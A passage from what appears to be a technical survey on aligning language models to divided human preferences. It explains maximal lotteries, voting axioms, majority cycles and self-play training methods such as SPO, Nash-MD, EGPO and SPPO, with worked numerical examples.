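A KL penalty also removes most of the contrast in stability. Near ε = 0, the fitted scores are approximately ε for y1, −ε for y2 and zero for y3. If ε = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and the reference policy produces all three responses equally often, the trained policy produces y1 about 37% of the time, y3 33% and y2 30%. The trained policy therefore also changes gradually with ε. However, its variety comes from the reference policy, not the annotators, so if the reference policy rarely produced y3, the trained policy would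 rarely produce it either.

The equilibrium can also jump when a majority reverses. With only two responses, it switches entirely from one to the other as support passes 50%. In the three-group population, suppose annotators move from the c, a, b group to the a, b, c group. As the a, b, c group grows from 45% towards 50%, the weight of a rises smoothly from 0.6 to 0.7. Beyond 50%, a becomes the Condorcet winner and its weight jumps to 1. The equilibrium in the example of Munos and colleagues changes smoothly only as long as none of the three majorities reverses.

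### Condorcet winners and added responses

Voting theorists often compare rules by the axioms they satisfy, which are properties that a good rule should arguably have. One axiom is that a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response, should always win. A maximal lottery satisfies this axiom because it gives a Condorcet winner all the weight. Any policy that sometimes produces another response loses to a policy that always produces the Condorcet winner.

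Liu and colleagues prove that the converse holds when there are no ties. If no Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium policy mixes at least three responses. A mixture of only two would lose to a policy that always produced whichever of them the majority preferred.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this property on simulated annotators with the same structure as the two-group population, with blue in place of a and red in place of b. When asked for a favourite colour, 60% of the annotators ranked the options blue, red, green and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons and used them to train two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model, one with a reward model and the other with the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues. Asked for its favourite colour, the first copy answered red nearly every time, and the second answered blue.

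With green removed from the options, the model trained on rewards switched to blue, although no annotator had changed their mind about red and blue. In a further test with three equal groups of annotators whose preferences formed a cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while reward training produced only green.

These results match the theory, but the conditions were favourable. The answers were single words, and the self-play algorithm looked up the exact percentages for each pair in the dataset. With ordinary text, a trained preference model would have to estimate them. A tenth of each training batch was also a uniform sample of the three colours.

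The test with green concerns another axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximal lotteries satisfy a limited form of it, because a policy that doesn't lose to any response on a list doesn't lose to any response on part of that list. So when the equilibrium is unique, adding a response changes the policy only if the new response receives some weight. Borda scores lack this property, which is why c can determine whether a or b scores higher in the two-group population.

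Adding a response that receives weight can change the relative weights of the others. Without c, the policy for the three-group population would always produce a. Adding c lowers the weight of a to 0.6 and raises the weight of b from zero to 0.1, even though b still loses to a by the same margin.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that escapes Arrow's impossibility theorem. This claim relies on a theorem that Brandl and Brandt published in 2020, and it holds only under that theorem's assumptions. People must have preferences over lotteries as well as over individual options, and these preferences must satisfy conditions such as continuity and convexity.

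### Merging populations and copying responses

Maximal lotteries also satisfy an axiom called population-consistency. If a lottery is maximal for each of two populations, it is also maximal for the two combined. The combined population's margins are weighted averages of the margins in each population, so a lottery with no negative margin in either has none in the combined population.

If two preference datasets separately lead to the same policy, training on both together should lead to it again. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is useful when developers reuse datasets. The guarantee does not apply when the datasets lead to different policies, even similar ones.

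The Borda count has this property too, but rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists cannot have it unless they randomise. Brandl and Brandt report that, with three options, the conflict can arise with nine or fewer voters. Maximal lotteries have the property and always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), present this as one possible resolution of the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

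Another axiom concerns clones, which Brandl and Brandt define as responses that every voter ranks next to one another. Adding clones of a response can change the order of Borda scores, but it does not affect the other responses' weights in a maximal lottery. The clones share the original's weight in the proportions they would have in a maximal lottery over the clones alone.

Suppose the three-group population also judges a reworded version of b, and 60% of annotators prefer it to the original. The new version receives all of b's weight of 0.1, and a and c keep their weights of 0.6 and 0.3. If annotators were evenly split between the two versions of b, the policy could divide the 0.1 between those versions in any way.

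Approximate copies can have a larger effect than exact ones. Halpern and colleagues note that they can change the lottery however close the approximation is. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer a to b, so the policy always produces a. We then add a', which is almost identical to a. If 51% prefer a' to a, but 51% prefer b to a', the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and each gets a weight of one third. Adding a slight rewording of a has therefore raised b's weight from zero to one third.

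The same thing happens if every 51% is replaced with 50.1%, so no fixed standard of similarity rules it out. But it happens only when a and b are nearly tied. If 65% preferred a to b, a near-copy of a would also beat b, and b would still get no probability. Near-copies therefore seem most likely to cause this problem when several different answers are almost equally popular.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both population-consistency and the condition on how clones share their weight. No deterministic rule satisfies both. Brandl and Brandt adapt the proof to finite electorates. Both versions also assume some milder conditions, for example that copying the whole electorate does not change the result.

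Other randomised rules satisfy only one of these two properties. A random dictatorship, which draws one voter and selects that person's favourite, is population-consistent but does not divide weight between clones in the required way. A lottery that uses the cubes of the margins divides the weight as required but is not population-consistent. In the three-group population, it would give weights of about 0.89 to a, 0.11 to c and less than 0.01 to b.

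### When extra support reduces a response's weight

The rule for three responses is awkward because a larger win for a over b reduces a's weight. That weight is m_bc divided by the sum of all three margins, and the larger win increases the sum.

A response can gain support and still lose weight in the maximal lottery. Suppose half of the 20% who rank c first in the three-group population preferred b to a. The rankings would then be a, b, c for 45%; b, c, a for 35%; c, a, b for 10%; and c, b, a for 10%. The margin of a over b would be only 0.10, and the weights would be 0.75 for a and 0.125 each for b and c. If the c, b, a group then ranked a above b, which restores the original population, the weight of a would fall from 0.75 to 0.6, although a had lost no support.

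Most of that weight goes to c, which rises from 0.125 to 0.3. Members of the last group want c most and a least, so they get a result they like better by pretending to prefer a to b, which gives them more c and less a. Maximal lotteries, like Borda scores, are therefore open to strategic answers. Exploiting this would require knowing a lot about everyone else's preferences, which ordinary annotators rarely do but an organised group might.

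### How often no response beats all the others

A maximal lottery differs from choosing the majority's favourite only when there is no Condorcet winner. The oldest estimates of how often this happens assume what voting theorists call impartial culture, in which each voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely.

With three options and three voters, 12 of the 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. With very many voters, the probability depends on the correlation between a's margins over b and c. This correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, because the two thirds of voters who rank a first or last vote the same way in both contests and the other third vote opposite ways. Two normally distributed margins with this correlation are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Any of the three options could be the Condorcet winner, so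 one exists with probability 3 × 0.304 = 0.912, which leaves a chance of about 8.8% that there is none.

This is higher than the roughly 6% in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, whose random shares often produce a population dominated by a few rankings. Under impartial culture with many voters, each of the six rankings has a share close to one sixth, so the majorities are narrow and a cycle forms more easily.

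The same calculation puts the probability at about 18% for four options, 25% for five, 49% for ten and roughly 90% for a hundred. A language model can give far more than a hundred responses to most prompts, so under this assumption a Condorcet winner would almost never exist.

Liu and colleagues study how the probability of a Condorcet winner changes as the number of responses, n, grows and the number of annotators stays fixed. They assume that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses. With three annotators, the probability falls approximately as 1/√n. With an even number of annotators, or a large odd number, it falls roughly as 1/n. Robert May proved in 1971 that it falls at least as fast as 1/√n under impartial culture, and in 2022 Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate for odd numbers of annotators.

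The paper's main advance is that the rates also hold when some responses are better than others. It uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and an annotator builds a ranking by drawing from the remaining responses one at a time, each with probability proportional to its weight. The proof requires all the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits, however many responses there are.

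Under the same assumptions, the probability that a majority cycle exists approaches one exponentially fast. When there is a cycle, no reward model can assign scores that match every majority preference. The equilibrium policy is less affected, because a cycle among poor responses doesn't change it if some other response beats them all.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences and that the equilibrium policy will usually mix responses. The Luce model gives weaker support for this than it might seem. In this model, the probability that a random annotator prefers y to y' is the weight of y divided by the combined weight of the two, which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights. The preferences of the population from which the annotators come therefore contain no cycles, and a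 reward model could represent them perfectly.

The cycles arise because a few annotators are an unreliable sample. If y has twice the weight of y', two thirds of the population prefer y, but a majority of three randomly chosen annotators prefers y' about 26% of the time. With enough responses, such errors will almost certainly produce a cycle. If the set of responses is fixed and the number of annotators keeps growing, the errors disappear and the response with the highest weight becomes the Condorcet winner. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on the majority votes of small panels, but it does not show that the majority preferences of a whole population form cycles.

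Requiring all weights to stay within fixed limits also means that the number of serious competitors keeps growing. Most possible strings of text are nonsense that would lose to any sensible answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues address this with the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. In their example of a request to summarise the French Revolution, there may be no single summary that beats all others, but a set of good ones may beat everything else. A maximal lottery puts all its weight on responses in this set.

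Preferences with more structure produce fewer cycles. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. Disagreements about tone or length may often have this form, while questions that involve several values are more likely to produce cycles.

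### Evidence from elections, labels and single judges

Cycles occur in real elections. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of 37 studies counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. This rate probably overstates how common cycles are in elections generally, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle.

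Majority cycles seem to be more common in small electorates. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least ten votes but only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Sampling error would produce this pattern, although small and large polls may also differ in other ways. These polls had far fewer options than a language model has possible responses, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an equilibrium policy would mix responses.

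Cycles among annotators are harder to measure because developers often collect only one label for each pair of responses. Suppose 65% of a population prefer a to b, 65% prefer b to c and 75% prefer a to c. There is no majority cycle, but if a different random annotator labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle about 20% of the time. In the three-group population, which does have a majority cycle, the figure is about 32%. Counting cycles in such labels would therefore greatly overstate the number of majority cycles. A reliable measurement needs many annotators for every pair in a set of responses to the same prompt.

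A single person can also have circular preferences, which is distinct from a cycle in a population. Swamy and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence that individual preferences are not always transitive. Munos and colleagues treat the question as unsettled. Liu and colleagues assume in their theorems that no individual has circular preferences.

The distinction matters when a language model acts as the judge. Munos and colleagues, for example, suggest that their preference model can start from such a judge's comparisons. A judge might prefer the more accurate of two summaries if the difference in accuracy is large, and the shorter one otherwise. Given a long, accurate summary, a short, less accurate one, and one in between, it may prefer the medium to the long, the short to the medium, and the long to the short. If it always answers this way, the three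 margins are equal and the equilibrium policy produces each summary a third of the time.

Three equal groups of annotators whose strict rankings form a cycle would lead to the same policy. Their mixture would reflect a real disagreement, whereas the judge's mixture results from an inconsistent standard that a developer might do better to correct. Developers often cannot tell the two cases apart from the preference table alone. Asking the same judge about all three pairs several times, with the order of the responses reversed, would help show whether the cycle comes from the judge.

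## How self-play finds the equilibrium

Self-play can find a maximal lottery without a complete table of margins, because it only needs comparisons between responses that the model produces. Training repeatedly compares these responses with each other and shifts probability towards the ones that win.

Earlier algorithms for the preference game usually trained two policies against each other. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is often unstable with neural networks and requires keeping two models in memory. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), needs only one.

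### One round of SPO

For each prompt, SPO repeats four steps:

1. Draw several responses from the current policy.
2. Compare every response with each of the others, using annotators or a preference model.
3. Give each response a reward equal to its average win rate against the others.
4. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, so that responses with high rewards become more likely.

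Suppose four draws in the three-group population give a, b, b and c. The reward for a is (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.45) / 3, or about 0.58. Each b gets 0.55 and c gets 0.32. The rewards average one half in every round because each win for one response is a loss for another, so the average cannot show whether the policy is improving.

With enough samples, a response's reward approaches P(y ≻ π_t), its win rate against the current policy π_t. The theoretical version of SPO uses this exact win rate, and for a single prompt its update is

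π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)),

where the step size η controls how far the policy moves in one round. Swamy and colleagues use margins instead of win rates as rewards, which gives the same update with half the step size.

A comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win. If the policy for the three-group population starts by producing each response a third of the time, and η = 1, the first four rounds are as follows.

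| Round | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Win rate of c | New share of a | New share of b | New share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.537 | 0.540 | 0.412 | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.531 | 0.409 | 0.371 | 0.374 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.406 | 0.386 | 0.382 | 0.232 |

The win rates in the first round are the Borda scores for evenly sampled responses, so b gains the most, as it would with a reward model. But b scores high because it beats c by a large margin, and this helps it less as c becomes rarer. By the third round, a has the highest win rate, and after the fourth it also has the largest share. A reward model trained once on the original samples would still rank b first.

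In the two-group population, the same process leads to the Condorcet winner, a, because a has a higher win rate against the policy than b once c falls below a fifth of the responses. From a uniform start with η = 1, c falls to 17% after three rounds. Response a then gains on b, overtakes it after the seventh round and eventually makes up almost all of the policy's responses.

### Why one model can play both sides

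The standard way to solve a zero-sum game by learning is to have two learners play many rounds against each other. The argument for dropping one of them relies on antisymmetry, meaning that the margin of x over y is the negative of the margin of y over x.

Suppose both learners use the same update rule and start with the same policy. In the first round, their opponents are identical, so each response has the same margin for either learner. Both learners then make the same update and start the second round with identical policies. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the second learner is always a copy of the first. If the update rule involves randomness, the two can share the same random numbers.

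The accuracy of the result depends on the learner's regret, which is the total margin the best single response would have earned against the same sequence of opponents, minus the total margin the learner earned. Let Regret(T) be an upper bound on regret after T rounds. For many standard algorithms, including the exponential update above, Regret(T)/T approaches zero as T grows.

A policy has a margin of zero against itself, so the learner earns nothing over the whole process. Its regret is therefore just the total margin of the best single response y:

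Σ_t M(y, π_t) = T · M(y, π̄) ≤ Regret(T).

Here M is the margin and π̄ is the average of the T policies. The equality holds because playing against the average policy is the same as playing against one of the T policies chosen at random. So no response can beat π̄ by more than Regret(T)/T.

Swamy and colleagues measure the error with the duality gap, which is the best margin any rival can achieve against π̄ minus π̄'s worst margin against any rival. By antisymmetry, these margins have the same size and opposite signs, so the gap is at most 2 · Regret(T)/T. No rival therefore beats π̄ more than 1/2 + Regret(T)/(2T) of the time.

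With n possible responses and a suitable step size, their bound on the gap after T rounds of the exponential update is 8 · √(ln n / T). With three responses, this guarantees that after about 44,000 rounds no rival wins more than 51% of the time. With a million responses, the same guarantee takes about 550,000 rounds. The bound therefore grows slowly with the number of responses, but halving it takes four times as many rounds.

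These figures assume that the learner receives the exact win rate of every response in every round. Swamy and colleagues also analyse a version in which the learner receives only one comparison per round, between two responses drawn from its current policy. The error still falls roughly as 1/√T if the number of possible responses is finite.

When one response is clearly the best, the guarantee improves to roughly 1/T. The simplest version requires this response to beat all the others by more than some margin Δ, and no two of the others to differ by more than Δ. The two-group population doesn't meet this condition, because a beats b by only 0.20 while everyone prefers b to c. Self-play still finds a in that population, but the improved guarantee doesn't apply.

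### Why the current policy circles the equilibrium

The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, not the last one. In the three-group population, the latest policy keeps cycling from b to a to c and back to b, as does a policy trained on repeatedly refitted reward models.

With very small steps from the uniform start, the policy follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. Along this loop, the shares range from 29% to 86% for a, 0.5% to 38% for b, and 8% to 61% for c. If a developer stopped training when c was at its peak, a rival that always produces b would beat the policy 63% of the time.

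With larger steps, the policy spirals away from the equilibrium π*. We can measure its distance from the equilibrium by KL(π* ‖ π_t). In one round, this distance changes by

ln E[exp(η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))],

where y is a draw from π_t. The exponent averages to zero, because a policy's average win rate against itself is one half. Since the exponential function is convex, the average of the exponentials is at least 1 and the distance can never fall. In the first round of the example it rises from 0.2007 to 0.2024.

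Averaging the policy over one closed loop does give the equilibrium. Each response ends the loop with the share it started with. A response's share grows when its win rate is above one half and shrinks when it is below, so its win rate must average one half over the loop. The average policy therefore ties with every response, which makes it the maximal lottery.

For a short list of responses, averaging policies means averaging a few probabilities. A language model does not store such a list, and averaging the parameters of several networks does not generally average their output probabilities. To use the exact average, a developer would have to save the model from every round and pick one at random for each response. In the three-group population, a small loop near the equilibrium takes about 94 rounds at η = 1. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes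 per parameter, so 94 saved versions would take up about 13 terabytes.

The practical version of SPO returns the single policy that performs best on validation data instead of the average policy. This is reasonable when there is a Condorcet winner, since the policy can converge to it. When there is a cycle, however, the theorem about the average does not apply to the returned policy.

### Experiments with SPO

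Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. They compared it with training against a reward model that they kept updating, which is closer to self-play than the usual method of fitting a reward model once. When they froze the reward model partway through training, performance consistently got worse.

The first experiment had three options and three groups of annotators, each with a preference about only one pair. Combining their preferences produced a cycle. By the rule for three responses, the equilibrium gives each option a weight equal to the size of the group that has no preference between it and the others. The researchers varied the group sizes and trained each policy for 50 million steps. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium in every case, while the reward-based policy usually settled on a single option.

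These results support the theorem, but because they are averages over all of training, they do not show that the final policy was close to the equilibrium. The reward-based method was also sensitive to how often its reward model was updated. With less frequent updates, the policy settled too early on an arbitrary option, and with more frequent updates, training became unstable.

A second experiment shows the difference between the average policy and the current one. It used Ant-v3, a simulated four-legged robot that can walk in any direction from a starting point. The researchers defined preferences over where the robot ended up. Each position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it around the circle, so no direction was best. A weaker preference favoured moving further from the centre, up to a distance of 10.

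The exact equilibrium was too hard to compute here, but by symmetry it should favour all directions equally and keep the robot away from the centre. Over training, the robot's final positions traced a circle with a radius of about 10. At any given time the policy favoured one direction, but that direction kept moving round the circle, so the policy's average over training looked as the theory predicts.

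Other experiments used standard control tasks in which a hidden reward determined which of two attempts was better. SPO matched or outperformed a reward model on these tasks, even though this setup should favour the reward model. It also used fewer comparisons (about 1 million against 2.5 million in one set of experiments), though the researchers had not tried to minimise this number for either method.

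The results were less favourable when the researchers randomly reversed some of the labels. SPO matched the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise, while SPO in these tests used the noisy comparisons directly. They leave open whether training a preference model first would remove the disadvantage. Random reversals resemble annotators' mistakes more than lasting disagreements between groups, so this experiment provides little evidence about divided populations.

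In the last task, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while staying below a limit in the final quarter of each attempt. SPO consistently learned to earn more in the first three quarters, while the reward-based method often struggled. The reward model scored each moment separately, so it could not easily represent a rule that applied only near the end. The comparison therefore depends partly on the choice of reward model.

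### The regularised preference game

One way to stop the cycling is to change the game. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to each player's payoff, as in standard RLHF. The first player's payoff becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Each player's payoff falls when its own policy moves away from the reference policy and rises when the opponent's does. The two payoffs still sum to one. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty partly by the accuracy of the preference model, and add that a developer may want to stay close to a policy known to be safe.

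The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose π and π' were both equilibrium policies. Because the game is constant-sum, each would be a best reply to π. With a KL penalty there is only one best reply to any opponent, so the two policies must be the same. The original game can have many equilibria, for example when annotators split evenly between two responses. In that case, the equilibrium policy of the regularised game produces the two responses in the same proportions as the reference policy.

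At the regularised equilibrium, the policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the formula for the best policy in RLHF, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. As τ approaches zero, the policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game. The table shows the effect of τ in the three-group population when the reference policy produces the three responses equally often. The last column gives the policy's win rate against its strongest rival, without the penalties.

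| Penalty weight | a | b | c | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.500 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.496 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.465 |
| τ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.460 |

A small penalty barely changes the policy, but at τ = 0.1 b's share triples, and at τ = 1 b is narrowly the most common response. A heavy penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference policy that a response's win rate against it is almost the same as its Borda score, measured against responses drawn from the reference policy. As the penalty grows, the equilibrium of the regularised game therefore moves from the maximal lottery towards the Borda ranking.

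The target also depends on the reference policy. If the reference produces a 45% of the time, b 45% and c 10%, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 becomes 69% a, 23% b and 8% c. At τ = 0.01 it is 65% a, 9% b and 26% c, which is much closer to the original equilibrium.

A Condorcet winner no longer gets all the weight. In the two-group population, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces response a 64% of the time, b 31% and c 5%. These proportions come from the reference policy and the penalty, and are close to the sizes of the two groups only by coincidence. A smaller τ would reduce the share of b even if the groups stayed the same size.

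### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD to find the regularised equilibrium without averaging past policies. The "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that includes the exponential update used by SPO. In each round, Nash-MD first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

This mixture multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them. For example, if the current policy produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the reference is uniform and ητ = 0.5, the mixture has probabilities of about 0.47, 0.19 and 0.33. The algorithm then uses the mixture as both the opponent and the starting point for the update:

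π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

If τ is zero, the mixture is the current policy and the update is the same as in SPO. Otherwise, the mixture pulls the policy slightly towards the reference in every round, which counteracts the outward spiral. The proof shows that the distance to the regularised equilibrium π*_τ satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term on the right shrinks the distance, and the second allows for the error from taking a step of finite size. With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ instead of reaching zero. Munos and colleagues therefore reduce the step size over time, setting it to 2/(τ(t+2)) in round t. In the first round, when t = 0, ητ equals 1 and the opponent is the reference policy itself. The current policy then has a growing influence on the mixture. With this schedule, the distance of the last policy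 after T rounds is at most

8 / (τ²(T+1)).

The bound guarantees a distance of 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 8 million at τ = 0.01. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to the original equilibrium, but the guarantee then requires many more rounds. These are worst-case figures, and convergence may be faster in practice.

Munos and colleagues compare Nash-MD with ordinary mirror descent on the same regularised game. Ordinary mirror descent uses the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture. Its last policy is also guaranteed to converge, but the speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy assigns to any response. This probability can be extremely small for long texts, and the bound for Nash-MD does not depend on it.

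### Returning to the original game

A developer who wants the original maximal lottery could use Nash-MD with a very small τ, but it would converge slowly. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead change the reference policy during training. They call the reference a magnet because the penalty draws the policy towards it.

For a fixed magnet, each update raises the payoff against the opponent while keeping the policy close to both the magnet and the previous policy. If the step size η is small enough, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ in every round. This linear convergence is eventually faster than any rate of the form 1/T. However, the largest allowed step is τ/L², where L measures how quickly the payoffs change with the policies. If L is 1 and τ is 0.1, the distance is guaranteed to shrink by only about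 1% a round.

Once the policy reaches the regularised equilibrium, it becomes the new magnet and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that each regularised equilibrium is strictly closer to the set of original equilibria than the previous one, unless the previous one was already in that set. The process can stop only when the magnet is its own regularised equilibrium. The penalty is then zero and every response the policy produces has the same win rate against the policy, so it cannot improve further.

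In the three-group population, with a uniform first magnet and τ = 0.1, the distance from the original equilibrium falls from 0.20 to 0.12 after the first stage, 0.08 after the second and 0.05 after the third. After the third stage, the policy produces *a* 72% of the time, *b* 11% and *c* 17%. It still moves around the equilibrium, but it now spirals inwards.

The proof shows that the process reaches an equilibrium of the original game in the limit, but it gives no convergence rate for the whole sequence of stages. It is also hard to tell when a stage has finished, so the practical version replaces the magnet after a fixed number of rounds. Replacing the magnet weakens the protection that a KL penalty provides, since the policy can move far from its starting model over many stages.

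Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, keep the reference fixed and change how the policy responds to its opponent. Each round has two steps:

1. Make a trial update using win rates against the current policy.
2. Go back to the current policy and make the real update using win rates against the trial policy.

In ordinary self-play, each update is computed against the current policy, which the update then changes. The trial step lets the algorithm account for part of this change in advance. In the three-group population, for example, if the trial policy produces c less often, b's wins over c will count for less in the real update. However, each round then needs two sets of win rates.

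Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO's last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium, and that the bound on its distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ητ in each round. Real comparisons provide only noisy estimates of the win rates. With this noise, the bound shrinks at the same rate but levels off at an amount proportional to the variance of the noise.

The theorem requires η to be no more than 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With three responses and τ = 0.1, the theorem's error bound can halve about every 49 rounds. With a million responses and the same τ, halving it takes about 14 million rounds. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for a language model, which can produce far more than a million responses, although a larger η may still work.

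Zhou and colleagues also obtain a guarantee for the original game. They use a uniform reference and make τ so small that the penalty has little effect on the solution. With three responses, for example, they would set τ to about 0.0046 to ensure that no rival wins more than 51% of the time. For a given number of responses, the required number of rounds then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed duality gap. The guarantee assumes exact win rates. A uniform reference is also unnatural for text, since it gives a random string of characters the same probability as a sensible answer of the same length.

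The methods differ both in which policy converges and in which game they solve:

| Method | Policy with a guarantee | Game | Guaranteed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Average of all policies | Original | Error falls roughly as 1/√T |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Regularised | Distance falls as 1/T |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Last policy | Regularised at each stage, original in the limit | Linear at each stage, no overall rate |
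| EGPO | Last policy | Regularised, or nearly original with a tiny τ and a uniform reference | Linear for the regularised game, about 1/ε rounds for the original |

Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with Nash-MD and several other algorithms in small simulated games with exact win rates. EGPO converged linearly, consistent with the theorem, and its advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. Nash-MD approached the equilibrium quickly at first but levelled off at a larger error, consistent with its bound for a constant step size. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well as EGPO, even though its known guarantee is weaker. The extra trial step therefore seems to matter most when the penalty is too weak to stop the cycling by itself.

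## Self-play training of language models

A round of self-play with three responses is simple enough to work out by hand, but a language model has too many possible responses for developers to find every win rate or rescale the updated probabilities to sum to exactly one. Instead, they train the model to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model is from the updated policy on a sample of responses.

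*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds such a loss from the exponential update. Its method, SPPO, tries to solve the same game as SPO, the algorithm that Swamy and colleagues tested on simulated robots, but the two groups worked independently. SPO relies on general reinforcement learning algorithms, which Wu, Sun and colleagues consider hard to run stably on large language models.

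### From the update to a loss

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so developers can calculate it for any given text. Taking logarithms of the exponential update gives a target for each response:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

The left side is the response's log ratio, which is positive if the response becomes more likely. Z is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible response. SPPO replaces log Z with η/2 and the exact win rate with an estimate P̂, then trains the new policy π to minimise

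E[(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))²],

where y is a draw from π_t. A response that wins more than half of its comparisons should become more likely, and one that wins fewer should become less likely.

The constant η/2 approximates log Z well when η is small, because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half. In the three-group population, with equal shares and η = 1, log Z is 0.502. Using 0.5 instead gives a, b and c target shares of 0.345, 0.350 and 0.307, which add up to 1.002.

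To estimate win rates, SPPO draws five responses to each prompt and uses PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to compare them. If the five responses in the three-group population are a, a, b, b and c, and identical responses tie, the estimated win rates are 0.55 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.40 for c. With η = 1, the targets are 0.05, 0 and −0.10, so a should become about 5% more likely and c about 10% less likely. In the experiments, SPPO trained on only the two responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, which would be a and c in this example.

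However, the experiments used η = 1000. The targets in the example would then be 50, 0 and −100, and a log ratio of 50 means multiplying a probability by about 5 × 10²¹. This is impossible for a, which already makes up 40% of the sample. It may be possible for a long text, whose initial probability is tiny, but one pass through 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate probably moves the policy only slightly towards the target, so the trained policy is unlikely to be close to the exact update. For the three-group population, the exact update with η = 1000 would move the policy from equal shares to almost always b after one round, and to almost always a after the next.

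The constant is also less accurate at this setting. Wu, Sun and colleagues calculate log Z for two extreme cases with many responses. If a coin flip settles every comparison, log Z is η/2, or 500. If the responses have a strict ranking, it is about 993. They chose η/2 partly to allow for inconsistent preferences, and they suggest developers could tune the constant.

SPPO's convergence guarantee assumes small steps and many rounds, and it applies to the average of all the policies. The experiments ran three rounds and tested the policy from each. With η = 1000, the strongest guarantee the proof could give is that the average policy wins at least 0.05% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 50% at the equilibrium, so the evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

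### What the squared loss changes

SPPO's loss differs from DPO's in how it treats a pair of responses. Let w be the log ratio of the winner divided by η, and l the same quantity for the loser. DPO's loss depends only on the gap w − l. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a related method, minimises (w − l − 1)². If a judge always prefers the winner and the win rates come from this pair alone, SPPO minimises

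(w − 1/2)² + (l + 1/2)².

Suppose training makes both responses less likely, with w = −1 and l = −2. The gap is 1, so IPO's loss is zero, but SPPO's loss is 4.5. SPPO therefore pushes up the winner's probability as well as pushing down the loser's. Wu, Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO made losing responses less likely but barely changed the probability of winning ones.

"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" shows that SPPO's squared loss is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward. The main difference is that SPPO draws its responses at the start of each round, whereas standard reinforcement learning draws new ones for every update.

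### Losses that need only a winner and a loser

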